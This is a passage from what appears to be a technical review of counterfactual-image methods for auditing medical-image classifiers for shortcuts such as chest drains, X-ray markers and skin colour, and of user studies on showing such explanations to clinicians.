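6. Confirm the important ones with a test that does not depend on the generator.

A sample of 100 random cases is too small to identify a shortcut behind 3% of predictions. The shortcut has a 95% chance of appearing at least once (1 − 0.97^100), but it will typically appear only about three times, which is too few to distinguish it from occasional mistakes by the generator.

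The experts should not know which features are suspected, because people tend to find what they are looking for. Žigutytė and colleagues warn that confirmation bias can lead people who read heat maps to overestimate a classifier, and the same can happen with image pairs. It also helps to separate describing a change, such as "the drain is gone", from judging whether the drain is a shortcut, which is a question about both medicine and the data. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives an AI model a written criterion for this judgment. The model rates highlighted structures on chest X-rays from 0, for clear evidence of pneumothorax, to 10, for devices, image borders and traces of how the image was taken. But one of the prompts mentions that every pneumothorax case in the training data has a drain, so the ratings are not blind.

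The most direct way to confirm that the effusion classifier depends on the drain is to delete only the drain from patient C's X-ray and run the classifier again. Auditors can also compare the classifier's accuracy in real patients with and without drains. This needs no image editing, but patients with drains are usually sicker, so some other difference could explain the result. Auditors can also retrain the classifier without the feature and see whether its accuracy on new patients changes. This can mislead too, as the best-known case of shortcut learning in medical imaging shows.

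### COVID-19 and the letters on the X-ray

Early in the pandemic, many research groups trained classifiers on X-rays of COVID-19 patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. Any difference between the sources then predicted the label perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee showed the consequences in a 2021 study, which forms a chapter of DeGrave's *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024). They reproduced the usual training data by combining 408 images from an online COVID-19 collection with 112,120 from a single American hospital.

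The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased patient's image higher than a random healthy patient's. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.992 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from other hospitals, so the classifier lost about half of its advantage over guessing.

Researchers trained a CycleGAN to turn COVID-19 X-rays into negative ones and the reverse, to see what the classifiers might be using. It changed the opacity of the lungs, which is a real sign of the disease, but also the brightness of the image borders and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The CycleGAN was trained without the classifiers, so its changes reflected the differences between the sources of the positive and negative X-rays. The classifiers reliably gave the transformed images the opposite label, but this showed only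 that the features they used were among the changes.

The next test was therefore to edit the letters alone. Swapping the marker on one negative X-ray for a marker from a positive one raised the score from −13.86 to −0.01, which takes the predicted probability of COVID-19 from about one in a million to about one half. The opposite swap also had a large effect, lowering a positive X-ray's score from 10.00 to 4.37, but the probability was still 0.99, so a test that counted only changed diagnoses would have missed it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects, and the difference also appeared in a random sample of 20 X-rays.

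To remove the markers, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee cropped every image to its central 75% and retrained the classifiers, but performance at other hospitals did not improve. The swaps had shown that the markers mattered, so the retrained classifiers probably relied on other differences between the sources, such as the patients' position.

Better data helped more. Classifiers trained on positive and negative X-rays from the same hospitals and the same period had an AUC of 0.80 on images from elsewhere, compared with 0.70 for classifiers trained on 20 times as many images from less closely matched sources. Their heat maps still highlighted some regions outside the lungs. Testing at a new hospital would not have exposed every shortcut either. In both of the original datasets, the COVID-19 patients were more often men, so a classifier that used the patient's sex would have kept part of its advantage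 at the new hospital.

### Five melanoma classifiers

The most thorough audit of this kind is in dermatology. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, a preprint that later appeared as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes:

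- DeepDerm, a reproduction of an academic classifier known for matching dermatologists
- ModelDerm 2018, an academic classifier with a later version approved for use in Europe
- Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection, two smartphone apps
- SIIM-ISIC, a smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition

For each classifier, DeGrave and colleagues trained one generator on dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument held to the skin, and another on ordinary clinical photographs. They adapted the method of Singla and colleagues, in which a discriminator compares an altered image with real images that have the requested probability. If photographs of melanomas often include a ruler, that method's generator may add one to a "malignant" image even when the classifier ignores rulers. DeGrave and colleagues' discriminator compares the altered image with real images of every kind, so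 training no longer rewards such additions. They also showed the experts two altered versions of each lesion, one that the classifier called benign and one that it called malignant, so that a flaw the generator added to both would not appear as a difference between them.

The sample contained 100 dermoscopic images and 92 photographs. A lesion qualified only if its altered versions fell on the correct sides of the threshold for all five classifiers and two dermatologists judged them free of visible defects. This made the classifiers comparable but excluded lesions for which any of the generators produced poor images.

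The same two dermatologists then independently examined all 960 pairs, one for each combination of five classifiers and 192 lesions. A set of 20 pairs took about half an hour, so each dermatologist spent around 24 hours on the task. They did not know which image was the malignant version, and the pairs from different classifiers were in random order. For the first 100 pairs, they described the differences in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a list of terms, which the dermatologists used for the remaining pairs and could add to.

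| What differed | Effect on the prediction | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| darker lesion | towards melanoma, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic images | a recognised sign |
| atypical pigment network | towards melanoma in three classifiers, on dermoscopic images | a recognised sign |
| more hair | usually towards benign on dermoscopic images, sometimes towards melanoma on photographs | possibly the lesion's place on the body |
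| pinker surroundings | depends on the classifier | lighting or colour balance |
| darker surrounding skin | towards melanoma on photographs | skin tone, shadow or camera settings |

A darker lesion was the most frequent difference for every classifier except ModelDerm, perhaps because its developers never trained it on dermoscopic images. Darker surrounding skin was the second most frequent difference on photographs, and it was most prominent for SIIM-ISIC, which was trained only on images of light skin. The altered images could not show whether this classifier responded to skin tone itself or to poor lighting. Either would be concerning, because cameras often render dark skin less accurately.

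DeGrave and colleagues confirmed one of these findings independently. They digitally shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images and ran the classifiers again. Pinker images made DeepDerm's predictions more benign and Scanoma's more malignant, consistent with the dermatologists' counts. The largest change was a 0.17 fall in DeepDerm's output. They could not repeat this test for hair or pigment networks, because no reliable tool could change those features alone. The evidence is therefore stronger for colour than for everything else in the table, although the same attributes recurred when they retrained a generator.

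The dermatologists also said which image in each pair looked more like a melanoma. Scanoma agreed with them most closely, but other classifiers in the study were more accurate. Agreement with experts is therefore a poor substitute for measuring accuracy, even when the experts judge the images blind.

### One feature at a time

In the dermatology audit, an altered image could differ in several ways at once, and a striking change might distract the reader from a subtle one. Lang, Yaya-Stupp and colleagues changed one feature at a time in *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a study led and funded by Google. They studied eight prediction tasks, using chest X-rays and photographs of the retina or the front of the eye. Doctors can do some of these tasks, such as detecting cataracts, but not others, such as predicting from a photograph of the eye whether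 a patient has too little haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

Their generator, StylEx, is a StyleGAN trained so that its images keep the classifier's original output. This encourages its internal code to represent whatever the classifier uses. The search for features then runs as follows:

1. Move one number in the code up and down by a fixed multiple of its standard deviation, and record how the classifier's prediction changes.
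2. Repeat this for every number in the code and for many images.
3. Rank the numbers by the share of images in which the prediction changes by more than 0.15.
4. Discard any that push the prediction in opposite directions.
5. Generate animations of the highest-ranked features for a panel of experts.

A change of 0.15 does not always flip the prediction, so many of these images are not strictly counterfactuals, but they show the effects of different features separately. The fourth step guards against edits that make the image unrealistic, but it could also remove a genuine feature such as hair, which shifted predictions in different directions on different images in the dermatology audit.

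The classifiers in the study were retrained for it. Google Research's summary of the work, *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, notes that auditors can also apply the method to an existing classifier without modifying it.

The panel included machine-learning engineers, social scientists and a clinical specialist for each kind of image. For cataracts, the search found the spokes in the lens and the dimmer reflection that doctors already look for, which suggests it can recover known signs. For low haemoglobin, it found paler blood vessels on the eye, which make medical sense, but also thicker eyeliner. Adding eyeliner also raised the predicted likelihood that the patient was female. The panel concluded that the classifier was probably using make-up as a clue to sex and age, since low haemoglobin is common in women of reproductive age.

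Exposure also affected predictions of an abnormal chest X-ray. The panel suspected that portable machines were the reason, since their images vary more in quality and often show sicker patients. The paper describes the suspicious images as over-exposed in its results but under-exposed in its abstract, so even naming a visible change can be difficult.

The panel came up with some of its explanations after seeing results it hadn't expected. One classifier predicted whether a patient was Black, and a higher collarbone on the X-ray lowered that prediction. The panel had expected the opposite, because a high collarbone is typical of portable X-rays, which it thought would be more common among Black patients because they are hospitalised more often. It then suggested that the portable X-rays in the training data might include relatively many white patients. This may be right, and anyone with the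 data can check it. But the panel could have explained an effect in either direction, so its explanation is still only a hypothesis, and Lang and colleagues present their results as hypotheses.

### Classifiers with known answers

An audit can be wrong. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested one on classifiers for which they already knew the correct answers. Their diffusion model has seven settings, one for each sign on a dermatologists' checklist, such as irregular pigmentation or a blue-white veil over the lesion. The audit raises one setting from 0 to 1 and records how much the classifier's score changes.

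Rahman and colleagues set a passing threshold in advance, and the audit did not meet it. A control classifier trained to detect the veil responded more to the settings for blood vessels and pigmentation than to the veil setting. The audit was correct, because the classifier had learned to detect blood vessels. Almost no images in the collection have a clear veil, so the "high veil" and "low veil" training images differed by only 0.33 standard deviations in veil but by 1.22 in blood vessels. When they matched the training images on the six other signs, the audit identified the right feature in all 16 new controls, which covered four of the seven signs.

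They also trained 18 classifiers on shuffled diagnoses, from which the classifiers could learn nothing about melanoma. Even so, 13% of their responses were positive and significant on a standard statistical test, and 11 of the 18 responded most to pigmentation. A recurring feature is therefore not enough to show that a classifier uses it. Auditors also need to know how often the feature would recur for a classifier that does not use it, which neither of the 2023 studies measured in this way.

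The melanoma classifiers still stood out against this baseline. Raising the pigmentation setting increased the score in all 15 classifiers trained on one collection by an average of 3.12, enough to raise a probability from 0.10 to 0.72. Six classifiers trained on a different collection responded similarly. These results, obtained with a different generator, support DeGrave and colleagues' main finding, though Rahman and colleagues did not ask dermatologists to judge the images.

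The pigmentation setting also changed the veil, however. On realistic images, it raised a separate network's measure of the veil by 7.2 standard deviations and its measure of pigmentation by only 3.2, because the generator had learned from images in which the two occur together. A later analysis attributed only 3% to 18% of the effect on the score to the veil, but the measured changes explained less than a third of the variation in the classifiers' responses. It is therefore safe to conclude only that these classifiers respond to something that changes when a lesion becomes more irregularly pigmented.

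### Repairing the classifier

Neither 2023 study repaired the classifiers it examined. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist who worked on the melanoma audit, told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI that exposing the false association with hair would give developers a chance to correct it. Lang and colleagues suggest training separate classifiers for portable and standard chest X-rays.

*Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes the repair of a shortcut that its researchers had created. They trained effusion classifiers on X-rays in which the disease was associated with the X-ray view, at ten strengths from 0.50 to 0.95. They then generated versions of each test image from the other view. As the association grew stronger, the AUC fell towards chance on the altered images but declined more gradually on the originals, so testing only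 on the originals would have understated how much the classifiers depended on the view.

Adding counterfactual images to the training data reduced the share of predictions that changed with the view, without making the classifiers worse at detecting effusions. The researchers compared this with two other ways of enlarging the training set to the same size. They also measured the improvement using images from a second generator, because a classifier might merely have adapted to the style of the first. This is good evidence that the method works for a shortcut someone has already identified. As with the cropped COVID-19 images, the retrained classifier needs another audit in case it now relies on a different shortcut.

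Work on classifiers that predict many diseases at once is at an earlier stage. *RoentMod* uses two existing image models, with no further training, to add a chosen finding to a real chest X-ray. Its results suggest that current multi-disease classifiers may use shortcuts. One feature, such as the patient lying down, can be associated with several diseases, so a single shortcut may affect many predictions.

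*Visually Irrelevant Hallucinations in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests vision-language models that write reports. It splits a report into phrases, disrupts the part of the image each phrase describes, and checks how the model's new report differs. If the model still reports a "small left effusion" when the left lung base is unreadable, the phrase probably did not come from that region. This tests the statements in one report. Auditing the model would require collecting failures across many patients and looking for a common cause.

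### Missing features and unknown error rates

An audit can miss a feature that influences the classifier, because the generator may be unable to draw it or the experts may be unable to describe it. Lang and colleagues report animations in which the panel could see a change but could not explain it. DeGrave and colleagues note that a subtle change with a large effect on the prediction may go unnoticed, so their counts partly measure how visible a feature is. Rare features, such as a plaster beside the lesion, may not be in the sample at all. An auditor can reduce the risk of missing features that the generator cannot draw by searching again with the method of Kelly and colleagues, which needs no generator, but finding no shortcuts does not prove that the classifier has none.

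Confirming that a classifier uses a shortcut, however, reveals little about how many mistakes the shortcut causes. The drain always adds 3 points to the effusion classifier's score, but it produces a false alarm only in a patient without an effusion whose lung base has an opacity between 0.125 and 0.875. Suppose that half of all patients with drains fit this description. The shortcut then causes 10 false alarms per 1,000 X-rays on a general ward where 2% of X-rays show a drain, and 200 per 1,000 in an intensive care unit where 40% do, although the classifier and its counterfactual images are the same in both places.

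Counting errors requires real patients. One early study tested a commercially approved skin cancer classifier on lesions before and after doctors had drawn on the surrounding skin with surgical ink. According to Rahman and colleagues, the ink lowered the classifier's specificity, the share of harmless lesions it correctly identified, from 84.1% to 45.8%. Among 1,000 harmless lesions, false alarms would rise from 159 to 542. Such a figure gives a hospital more to act on than knowing only that the classifier responds to ink.

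### Acting on many cases

Evidence from many images can be strong even when each image is unreliable. Suppose auditors generate counterfactuals for 200 patients with chest drains, and the drain disappears in 120 of them. With a control classifier that ignores drains, it disappears in 40. The difference of 80 is far too large to be chance, so the classifier under audit almost certainly uses the drain. But for any one of the 120 patients, there may be a one in three chance that the drain would have disappeared anyway, if the generator removes drains as often as it did with the control, and the image doesn't show whether it would have.

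A general finding about the classifier also doesn't transfer to each patient. The dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of SIIM-ISIC's dermoscopic pairs, but this doesn't establish whether a particular photograph's colour affected its diagnosis. Lang and colleagues say that their workflow is for studying models and datasets and may not consistently explain why a model gave a particular output.

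Developers, hospitals and regulators decide how the classifier will be used across all patients, so they need to know how it behaves over many cases. They can be justified in acting without an explanation for each patient. Developers can retrain the classifier, hospitals can standardise lighting or stop using it for certain patients, and regulators can ask for test results covering the cameras and skin tones it will be used with.

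Restricting when the software is used can also improve a clinician's reliance on it without changing how the clinician reads images. In the earlier example of 100 positive predictions, 30 depended on the drain, and half of those were wrong. If those 30 patients are the only ones with drains, a rule against using the software on patients with drains raises the accuracy of its positive predictions from 78% to 90%. The clinician only has to notice the drain. The rule is cruder than an explanation because it would also exclude a patient with a drain whose lung base is so opaque that the software would report an effusion even without the drain. A counterfactual image could identify that patient, if the clinician understands what it shows.

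## Showing a counterfactual to clinicians and testing what they understand

Unlike an auditor, a clinician usually has one patient, one altered image and a few minutes to interpret it. The display's designer has to decide how to present the change, how large to make it, and whether and when to show it. The user studies described below compared kinds of explanation rather than ways of displaying them, so most of the advice on display is based on reasoning about how each display could mislead.

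### Ways to display the change

| Display | What speaks for it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| two images side by side | the clinician can compare them at leisure, with the real scan always in view | small changes are easy to miss |
| slider | the clinician can go back and forth over one spot | the positions in between may be mere blends of two images |
| animation | movement draws the eye to small changes | it draws the eye to irrelevant changes too |
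| difference map | it marks every area that changed | it does not show what the area changed into |
| text | it can name the feature and give both probabilities | someone has to name the feature correctly |

A slider and an animation can look alike, but their intermediate images represent different things. Mertes and colleagues used a slider that blends the original and the counterfactual pixel by pixel. If the generator has deleted a chest drain, the halfway position shows a half-transparent drain, which no real X-ray contains, and nobody has checked how the classifier responds to it. In the video that Singla and colleagues used, the generator produced each frame for a requested probability, so a display could show the classifier's actual output below each frame.

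Difference maps can hide the direction of a change. Singla and colleagues calculated theirs from absolute differences, so an area that darkens from 0.5 to 0.3 looks the same as one that brightens from 0.3 to 0.5. For an enlarged heart, such a map shows a bright rim but not whether the heart has grown or shrunk. Using one colour for brightening and another for darkening solves this. The map also works better alongside the images than in place of them. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays*, the radiologists saw an animation together with a heat map of the changes.

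Only text can tell clinicians what a counterfactual image is meant to show. For patient C, a caption might read: "This image tests the software. With the drain deleted and the lung unchanged, the probability of effusion falls from 0.67 to 0.09." The first sentence warns clinicians not to mistake the image for a picture of the patient in good health. To write the second, someone must first have identified the drain as what changed. In the melanoma audit, dermatologists described the changes by hand, which is too slow for routine use. A hospital would therefore need captioning software, and a hurried clinician might not notice when that software named the wrong feature.

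With any of these displays, clinicians should compare the counterfactual with the generator's unedited version of the scan. Singla and colleagues' images are only 256 × 256 pixels, much smaller than a standard chest X-ray. The counterfactual therefore looks coarser everywhere than the full-size original, and a clinician comparing the two could mistake the loss of a fine line for part of the explanation. The full-size scan should stay on screen for diagnosis.

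### A boundary case or an exaggerated one

Mertes and colleagues exaggerated the changes in their counterfactual images for people without medical training. They suggest that experts may find such images overdone and may benefit more from images close to the decision boundary, but they did not test this thoroughly.

However, an image at the boundary can hide a shortcut, because patient C's prediction can flip with the drain still in place. A clinician who stops a video at the boundary may never see the drain disappear.

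Exaggeration can make a borderline diagnosis look as firm as a confident one, because predictions with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 can lead to equally dramatic final images. A sensible compromise is to show the whole series, mark the frame where the prediction switches, and print the probability below each frame.

### Before or after the clinician's own reading

In a pilot study with ten people, Mertes and colleagues found that participants often projected their own reasoning onto the classifier. In the main study, they therefore asked participants for their own diagnosis before asking them to predict the classifier's. Singla and colleagues also asked for a diagnosis first, to make sure participants had looked carefully at the X-ray. The same order suits a clinic, because a clinician who has already written down a reading can compare it with the software's.

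Software could save time by offering the explanation only when the clinician and the classifier disagree. That seems to be when clinicians most want it. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence*, a synthesis of interview studies and similar research, reports that clinicians were frustrated when software disagreed with them and could not explain why. But under this rule, clinicians would get no explanation when they and the classifier make the same mistake.

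Clinicians can also be misled when the classifier agrees with them. Singla and colleagues showed participants a diagnosis with no explanation. In 23 of 72 responses, participants attributed their understanding to the diagnosis being correct, or assumed that the classifier worked as they did, for instance by comparing the width of the heart with that of the chest. They could have made the same comments about a classifier that relied on a shortcut whenever it was right, so the explanation should be available on request even when the clinician and the classifier agree.

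### When to show nothing

If the altered image does not flip the prediction, the software should hide it and display a message that the search failed. Clinicians who see only an empty panel might conclude that no change could have flipped the prediction.

The software should also withhold an image changed so much that it seems to show another patient. A simple limit on distance from the original image could also exclude the removal of a drain, so it is better to measure change outside the area where the edit is concentrated, such as in the ribs and the opposite lung, which should stay the same.

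A third reason to withhold the image is that the scan is unlike those the generator learned from, such as one with a rare implant. Running the classifier on the generator's reconstruction of the scan, before any edits, catches some of these cases. If the prediction already differs from the one for the original scan, as it sometimes did with Latent Shift, the clinician should not see the image, but the developers should be told.

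Each of these rules will affect some patients more than others. Developers should count how often the software withholds an image for each diagnosis and patient group, because an explanation that is usually missing for patients with implants cannot help anyone judge predictions about them.

### Keeping the image out of the medical record

In the study of retinal photographs described earlier, ophthalmologists could hardly distinguish generated images from real ones. If a "no effusion" version of patient C's X-ray ended up in the hospital's archive, a radiologist who compared next month's scan with it would conclude that the fluid was new. Developers might also later collect it as a training image of a healthy chest. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024), whose *MiMICRI* combines parts of different patients' heart scans, warn that such images should never be presented as real.

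A label such as "synthetic image" written across the picture remains visible in a screenshot, but a note in the file's metadata is lost. Archive software can use the metadata to reject the file, however, so a display needs both. EU law now requires a machine-readable mark on images that AI systems generate. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, the requirement applies from 2 August 2026 for systems that reach the market on or after that date, and from 2 December 2026 for older ones. A mark that only machines can read does not warn a radiologist, so developers remain responsible for adding the visible label.

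Legal requirements for explanation are less demanding. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee such a system can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, these duties apply to AI in medical devices only from 2 August 2028. They may change before then. *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026), a press release of 30 September from the German association of technical inspection bodies, warns that a reform of device law could take medical devices out of the Act. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discussed automation bias in its 2022 guidance on decision-support software. Its non-binding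 principles, published with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024, recommend telling users how a device reaches its results when that information is available. None of these texts requires counterfactual images, and a developer could try to meet them with another kind of explanation.

### Predicting the classifier's answer

Mertes and colleagues tested their counterfactuals on people recruited through an online platform and analysed the answers of 118 participants, only eight of whom reported experience in health care. They randomly assigned each participant to see one of three kinds of explanation for the same pneumonia classifier: counterfactual images, LIME or LRP. LIME highlights the image regions that mattered most to a prediction. LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation) traces the prediction back through the network to individual pixels.

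Each participant saw 12 X-rays. The classifier was right about six and wrong about six, and each set of six was split evenly between pneumonia and healthy lungs. For each X-ray, participants gave their own diagnosis, used the slider to predict the classifier's answer, and then learned the actual answer it had given. They earned a bonus for correctly predicting at least eight of the 12 answers.

The counterfactual group predicted the answers much better than the others. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference between group averages in standard deviations) was 1.47 compared with LRP and 1.55 compared with LIME. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average member of the counterfactual group did better than about 93% of the LRP group. The counterfactual group also reported more trust in the classifier than the LRP group (d = 0.58), but the difference from the LIME group was not significant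 (p = 0.07). The paper gives a t-value of −0.29 for that comparison, which would mean a p-value above 0.7, so one of the two figures must be a misprint.

However, participants could do well on the prediction task without understanding the classifier. A counterfactual always moves away from the label the classifier gave. If the lungs clear as the slider moves, the classifier must have labelled the X-ray "pneumonia", and if they cloud over, it must have labelled it "healthy". Anyone who noticed this pattern could predict nearly every label, and the feedback after each X-ray made it easy to notice. The heat maps didn't give this clue because they highlighted similar areas of the lung for both labels.

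A fake explanation would have worked just as well. A program could have looked up the classifier's answer and then cleared or clouded the lungs in a standard way, whatever the classifier had responded to, and participants could have used the direction of the change in the same way. The result is therefore good evidence that people without medical training can see which way an image has changed, but weak evidence that they learned what the classifier depends on.

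The study's second test is harder to pass this way. After the 12 X-rays, participants described which features they thought the classifier used, and raters gave them up to two points for mentioning opacity in diseased lungs and clarity in healthy ones. The counterfactual group again did better, but by a smaller margin (d = 0.85 compared with LRP and 0.66 compared with LIME).

But the raters counted opacity as the right answer because it defines the "pneumonia" images in the training data, and nobody had tested whether the classifier relied on it alone. Some participants in the heat-map groups wrote that the classifier looked at the abdomen, the spine or the armpits. Answers that named only such regions received no points, although they could have been the best answers in the study if the classifier had learned a shortcut.

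A stricter test would remove the explanation before asking for predictions. Radiologists could first study explained cases from the effusion classifier, then predict its answers for new X-rays without any altered images. The most informative X-rays are those on which the classifier errs in a predictable way:

| New X-ray | Truth | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|
| opacity 0.30, drain, fluid already gone | no effusion | effusion (probability 0.67) |
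| opacity 0.60, no drain, fluid present | effusion | no effusion (probability 0.25) |

A radiologist who understands the role of the drain will predict both answers correctly, while one who assumes that the classifier reads X-rays as a radiologist does will get both wrong. Knowing which way counterfactuals move does not help, because none is shown. Comparison with a control group that studied fake explanations of the kind described above would show how much radiologists had learned from the genuine ones.

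### Trust in a classifier that was wrong half the time

The higher trust is not evidence of a good explanation either. The classifier got 91.7% of its test images right but only half of the 12 in the study. Participants saw its answers but not the true diagnoses, so people without medical training had little way of knowing how often it was wrong. With half its answers wrong, an explanation that helped people judge the classifier correctly should have lowered their trust.

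Mertes and colleagues point out that the LIME group trusted the classifier about as much as the counterfactual group did, despite understanding it less, and that this trust may not have been justified. The same doubt applies to the counterfactual group. Its members were also more confident that they could use such explanations to detect pneumonia in future (d = 0.78 compared with LRP), although half the diagnoses explained to them had been wrong.

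More encouragingly, the counterfactual group was more confident in its predictions of the classifier's answers, but only when those predictions were correct. This may be another effect of the same clue, since people who had worked out which way the images move would have been both confident and correct.

### Radiology residents

Singla and colleagues tested their explanations on 12 radiology residents, who had finished medical school and spent at least a year in specialist training. The residents judged six X-rays for an enlarged heart. The classifier had given two of the X-rays a high probability, two a low probability and two a probability near 0.5. For each X-ray, the residents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that they understood how the system made its assessment.

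| Explanation | Average rating of understanding |
|---|---|
| none | 3.14 |
| CycleGAN video | 3.24 |
| saliency map | 3.31 |
| counterfactual video | 3.72 |

Only the difference between the counterfactual video and no explanation was statistically significant (p = 0.018), so the study did not establish that counterfactuals are easier to understand than saliency maps. Even the significant result is uncertain, because the analysis treated 288 ratings as independent although they came from 12 people and six X-rays. Also, the residents always saw the version without an explanation first, so some of the improvement may have come from spending longer with the X-ray.

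The paper reports that 57% of responses chose the counterfactual video as the most helpful explanation. It also reports average helpfulness scores of 0.24 for the video and 0.18 for the saliency map, which do not obviously fit that percentage.

The residents' comments are more informative than the averages. Many found the saliency maps correct but incomplete, because the maps highlighted part of the heart and left out its border, which a radiologist needs to judge the heart's size. The counterfactual video showed the border moving, so the residents could see what about the heart mattered, as the video's designers had hoped.

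The comparison with the CycleGAN shows that ratings of realism are a poor guide to usefulness. The residents thought its images looked more like chest X-rays (4.55 compared with 4.24) and more like the same patient (4.51 compared with 4.14). But a video that doesn't change will always resemble the patient, and in 23 responses the residents could see no change. The CycleGAN flipped the classifier's prediction in only 43% of cases for this diagnosis.

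The residents also noticed changes unrelated to heart size, such as a shift in the overall density of the image, in 17 responses. Singla and colleagues suggest that the classifier may have learned to use these features as shortcuts. However, residents also reported such changes in 17 responses to the CycleGAN videos, and the CycleGAN was trained without the classifier. The changes may therefore come from differences between the groups of training images. Only a test on the classifier could show whether it uses these features.

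### A cardiologist's objection

MiMICRI, software by Guo and colleagues, divides an MRI scan of the heart into the cavity of the left ventricle, the muscle around it and the cavity of the right ventricle. The user picks one or more of these parts, and the software replaces them with the same parts from other patients' scans and runs the classifier again. The user therefore doesn't have to guess afterwards what the edit was meant to change.

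Guo and colleagues showed the software to a paediatric cardiologist and a data scientist who works on heart imaging, in three meetings of about an hour. Both found the software easier to interpret than existing methods. The cardiologist wanted replacement parts to come from patients with similar clinical characteristics, so that a changed prediction would not merely reflect a difference such as body weight. The data scientist thought this filtering might be unnecessary for developing a model.

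The cardiologist also judged some of the combined images clinically implausible. The muscle of the left ventricle encloses its cavity, so one patient's muscle could not surround another patient's cavity. An automatic check had passed images that the cardiologist rejected: Guo and colleagues had run segmentation software on a sample, and it had found all the parts where they should be.

The objection affects what a user can conclude about the classifier, which predicts high blood pressure. In a test that produced 23,226 combined images, replacing the muscle alone never changed the prediction, although a thickened muscle is one of the first signs a doctor looks for. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the way the parts depend on each other, but the classifier may not use the muscle at all. Its AUC was only 0.65, so it could easily have missed a sign that doctors use. A clinician who sees only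 the combined image cannot tell a limitation of the method from a fault in the classifier.

### Nurses and physicians reading patient records

The largest of these studies with clinicians favoured a different kind of explanation. In a July 2026 preprint, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues surveyed 39 nurses and physicians. The model being explained predicts whether a patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. It uses 55 measurements from the patient's record, such as heart rate and blood pressure over time, but no images.

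The participants saw three explanations of each prediction. An attribution explanation listed the measurements that had raised the predicted risk most. A counterfactual replaced a few of the patient's measurements with another patient's until the predicted risk fell below a threshold. A rule gave conditions that were enough to keep the predicted risk high. After each explanation, participants rated from −2 to +2 how much they agreed that it had increased their trust.

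| Explanation | Increased trust | Easy to understand | Changes to the clinician's ranking of measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| attribution | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| counterfactual | 0.37 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| rule | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.68 |

The differences in trust between attribution and the other two types were statistically significant in these ratings, but not when participants rated each type again at the end. The last column comes from a task in which clinicians ranked the five measurements they considered most important and could revise the ranking after each explanation.

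The study's design somewhat favored attribution. An attribution explanation is a list of important measurements, so it fits a ranking task better than a counterfactual does. Brown and colleagues also added to the attribution display any measurement that appeared in the other two explanations. It therefore contained more information, with five to seven measurements compared with three to five in the counterfactual.

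As in the GANterfactual study, higher trust is hard to interpret. All five cases were synthetic patients chosen because the model rated them high-risk, and a physician had confirmed that they looked high-risk. The clinicians never saw a prediction they had good reason to reject, so an explanation that always increased trust would have scored best.

Of the 39 participants, 18 wanted to see several types of explanation together, and 15 of those 18 included counterfactuals. Most preferred a short list of the main factors to a complete one. For an X-ray, these preferences suggest showing the counterfactual with a difference map and one sentence of text, and the rest only on request.

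### Why the results differ

The type of data probably accounts for much of the difference. An attribution explanation of a patient's record names a feature that raised the predicted risk, such as a high heart rate, and gives its value. Counterfactual images were meant to supply information that saliency maps leave out, but little is left out when the data are named measurements. Brown and colleagues' counterfactuals also changed several measurements at once, so a nurse could not tell whether heart rate or blood pressure had changed the prediction.

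Expertise may also matter. A radiology resident who sees a highlighted heart can guess that its size is the issue, but someone without medical training may not. This could explain why counterfactuals had a large advantage over heat maps in the GANterfactual study but only a small, non-significant one among the residents. However, the online participants predicted the classifier's answers, while the residents rated their own understanding, and people can feel that they understand a classifier when they do not. This difference in tasks could produce the same pattern even if expertise made no difference.

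The clinical question differs too. Someone reading an X-ray for pneumonia chooses between two answers, and a counterfactual shows what separates them. A nurse alerted to a deteriorating patient wants to know which measurement to act on, and a list of the main contributors shows that more directly. To find out which of these differences matters, researchers would have to vary them one at a time, for example by giving radiologists and people without medical training the same X-rays, explanations and prediction task.

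## Measuring whether reliance is better justified

Clinicians can like an explanation, and even predict the software's answers from it, without getting better at deciding when to follow those answers. To measure reliance, researchers have to give clinicians cases with a known diagnosis and record their decisions both when the software is right and when it is wrong.

### Two rates and the accuracy they produce

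Let a_R be the share of the software's right predictions that a clinician follows, and a_W the share of its wrong predictions that they follow. Discrimination is the difference, a_R − a_W. It is 1 for a clinician who follows every right prediction and no wrong ones, and 0 for one who follows right and wrong predictions equally often, whether always, never or at random.

When a diagnosis has only two possible answers, rejecting a wrong prediction means giving the right answer. If the software is right in a share p of cases, the clinician's accuracy is therefore

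accuracy = p · a_R + (1 − p)(1 − a_W)

Suppose the software is right 90% of the time, and a clinician follows 95% of its right predictions and 60% of its wrong ones. Her accuracy is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895, slightly worse than the software's. She can be more accurate than the software only by catching more errors than she adds, and in every 100 cases she catches 4 but adds 4.5 by rejecting right predictions.

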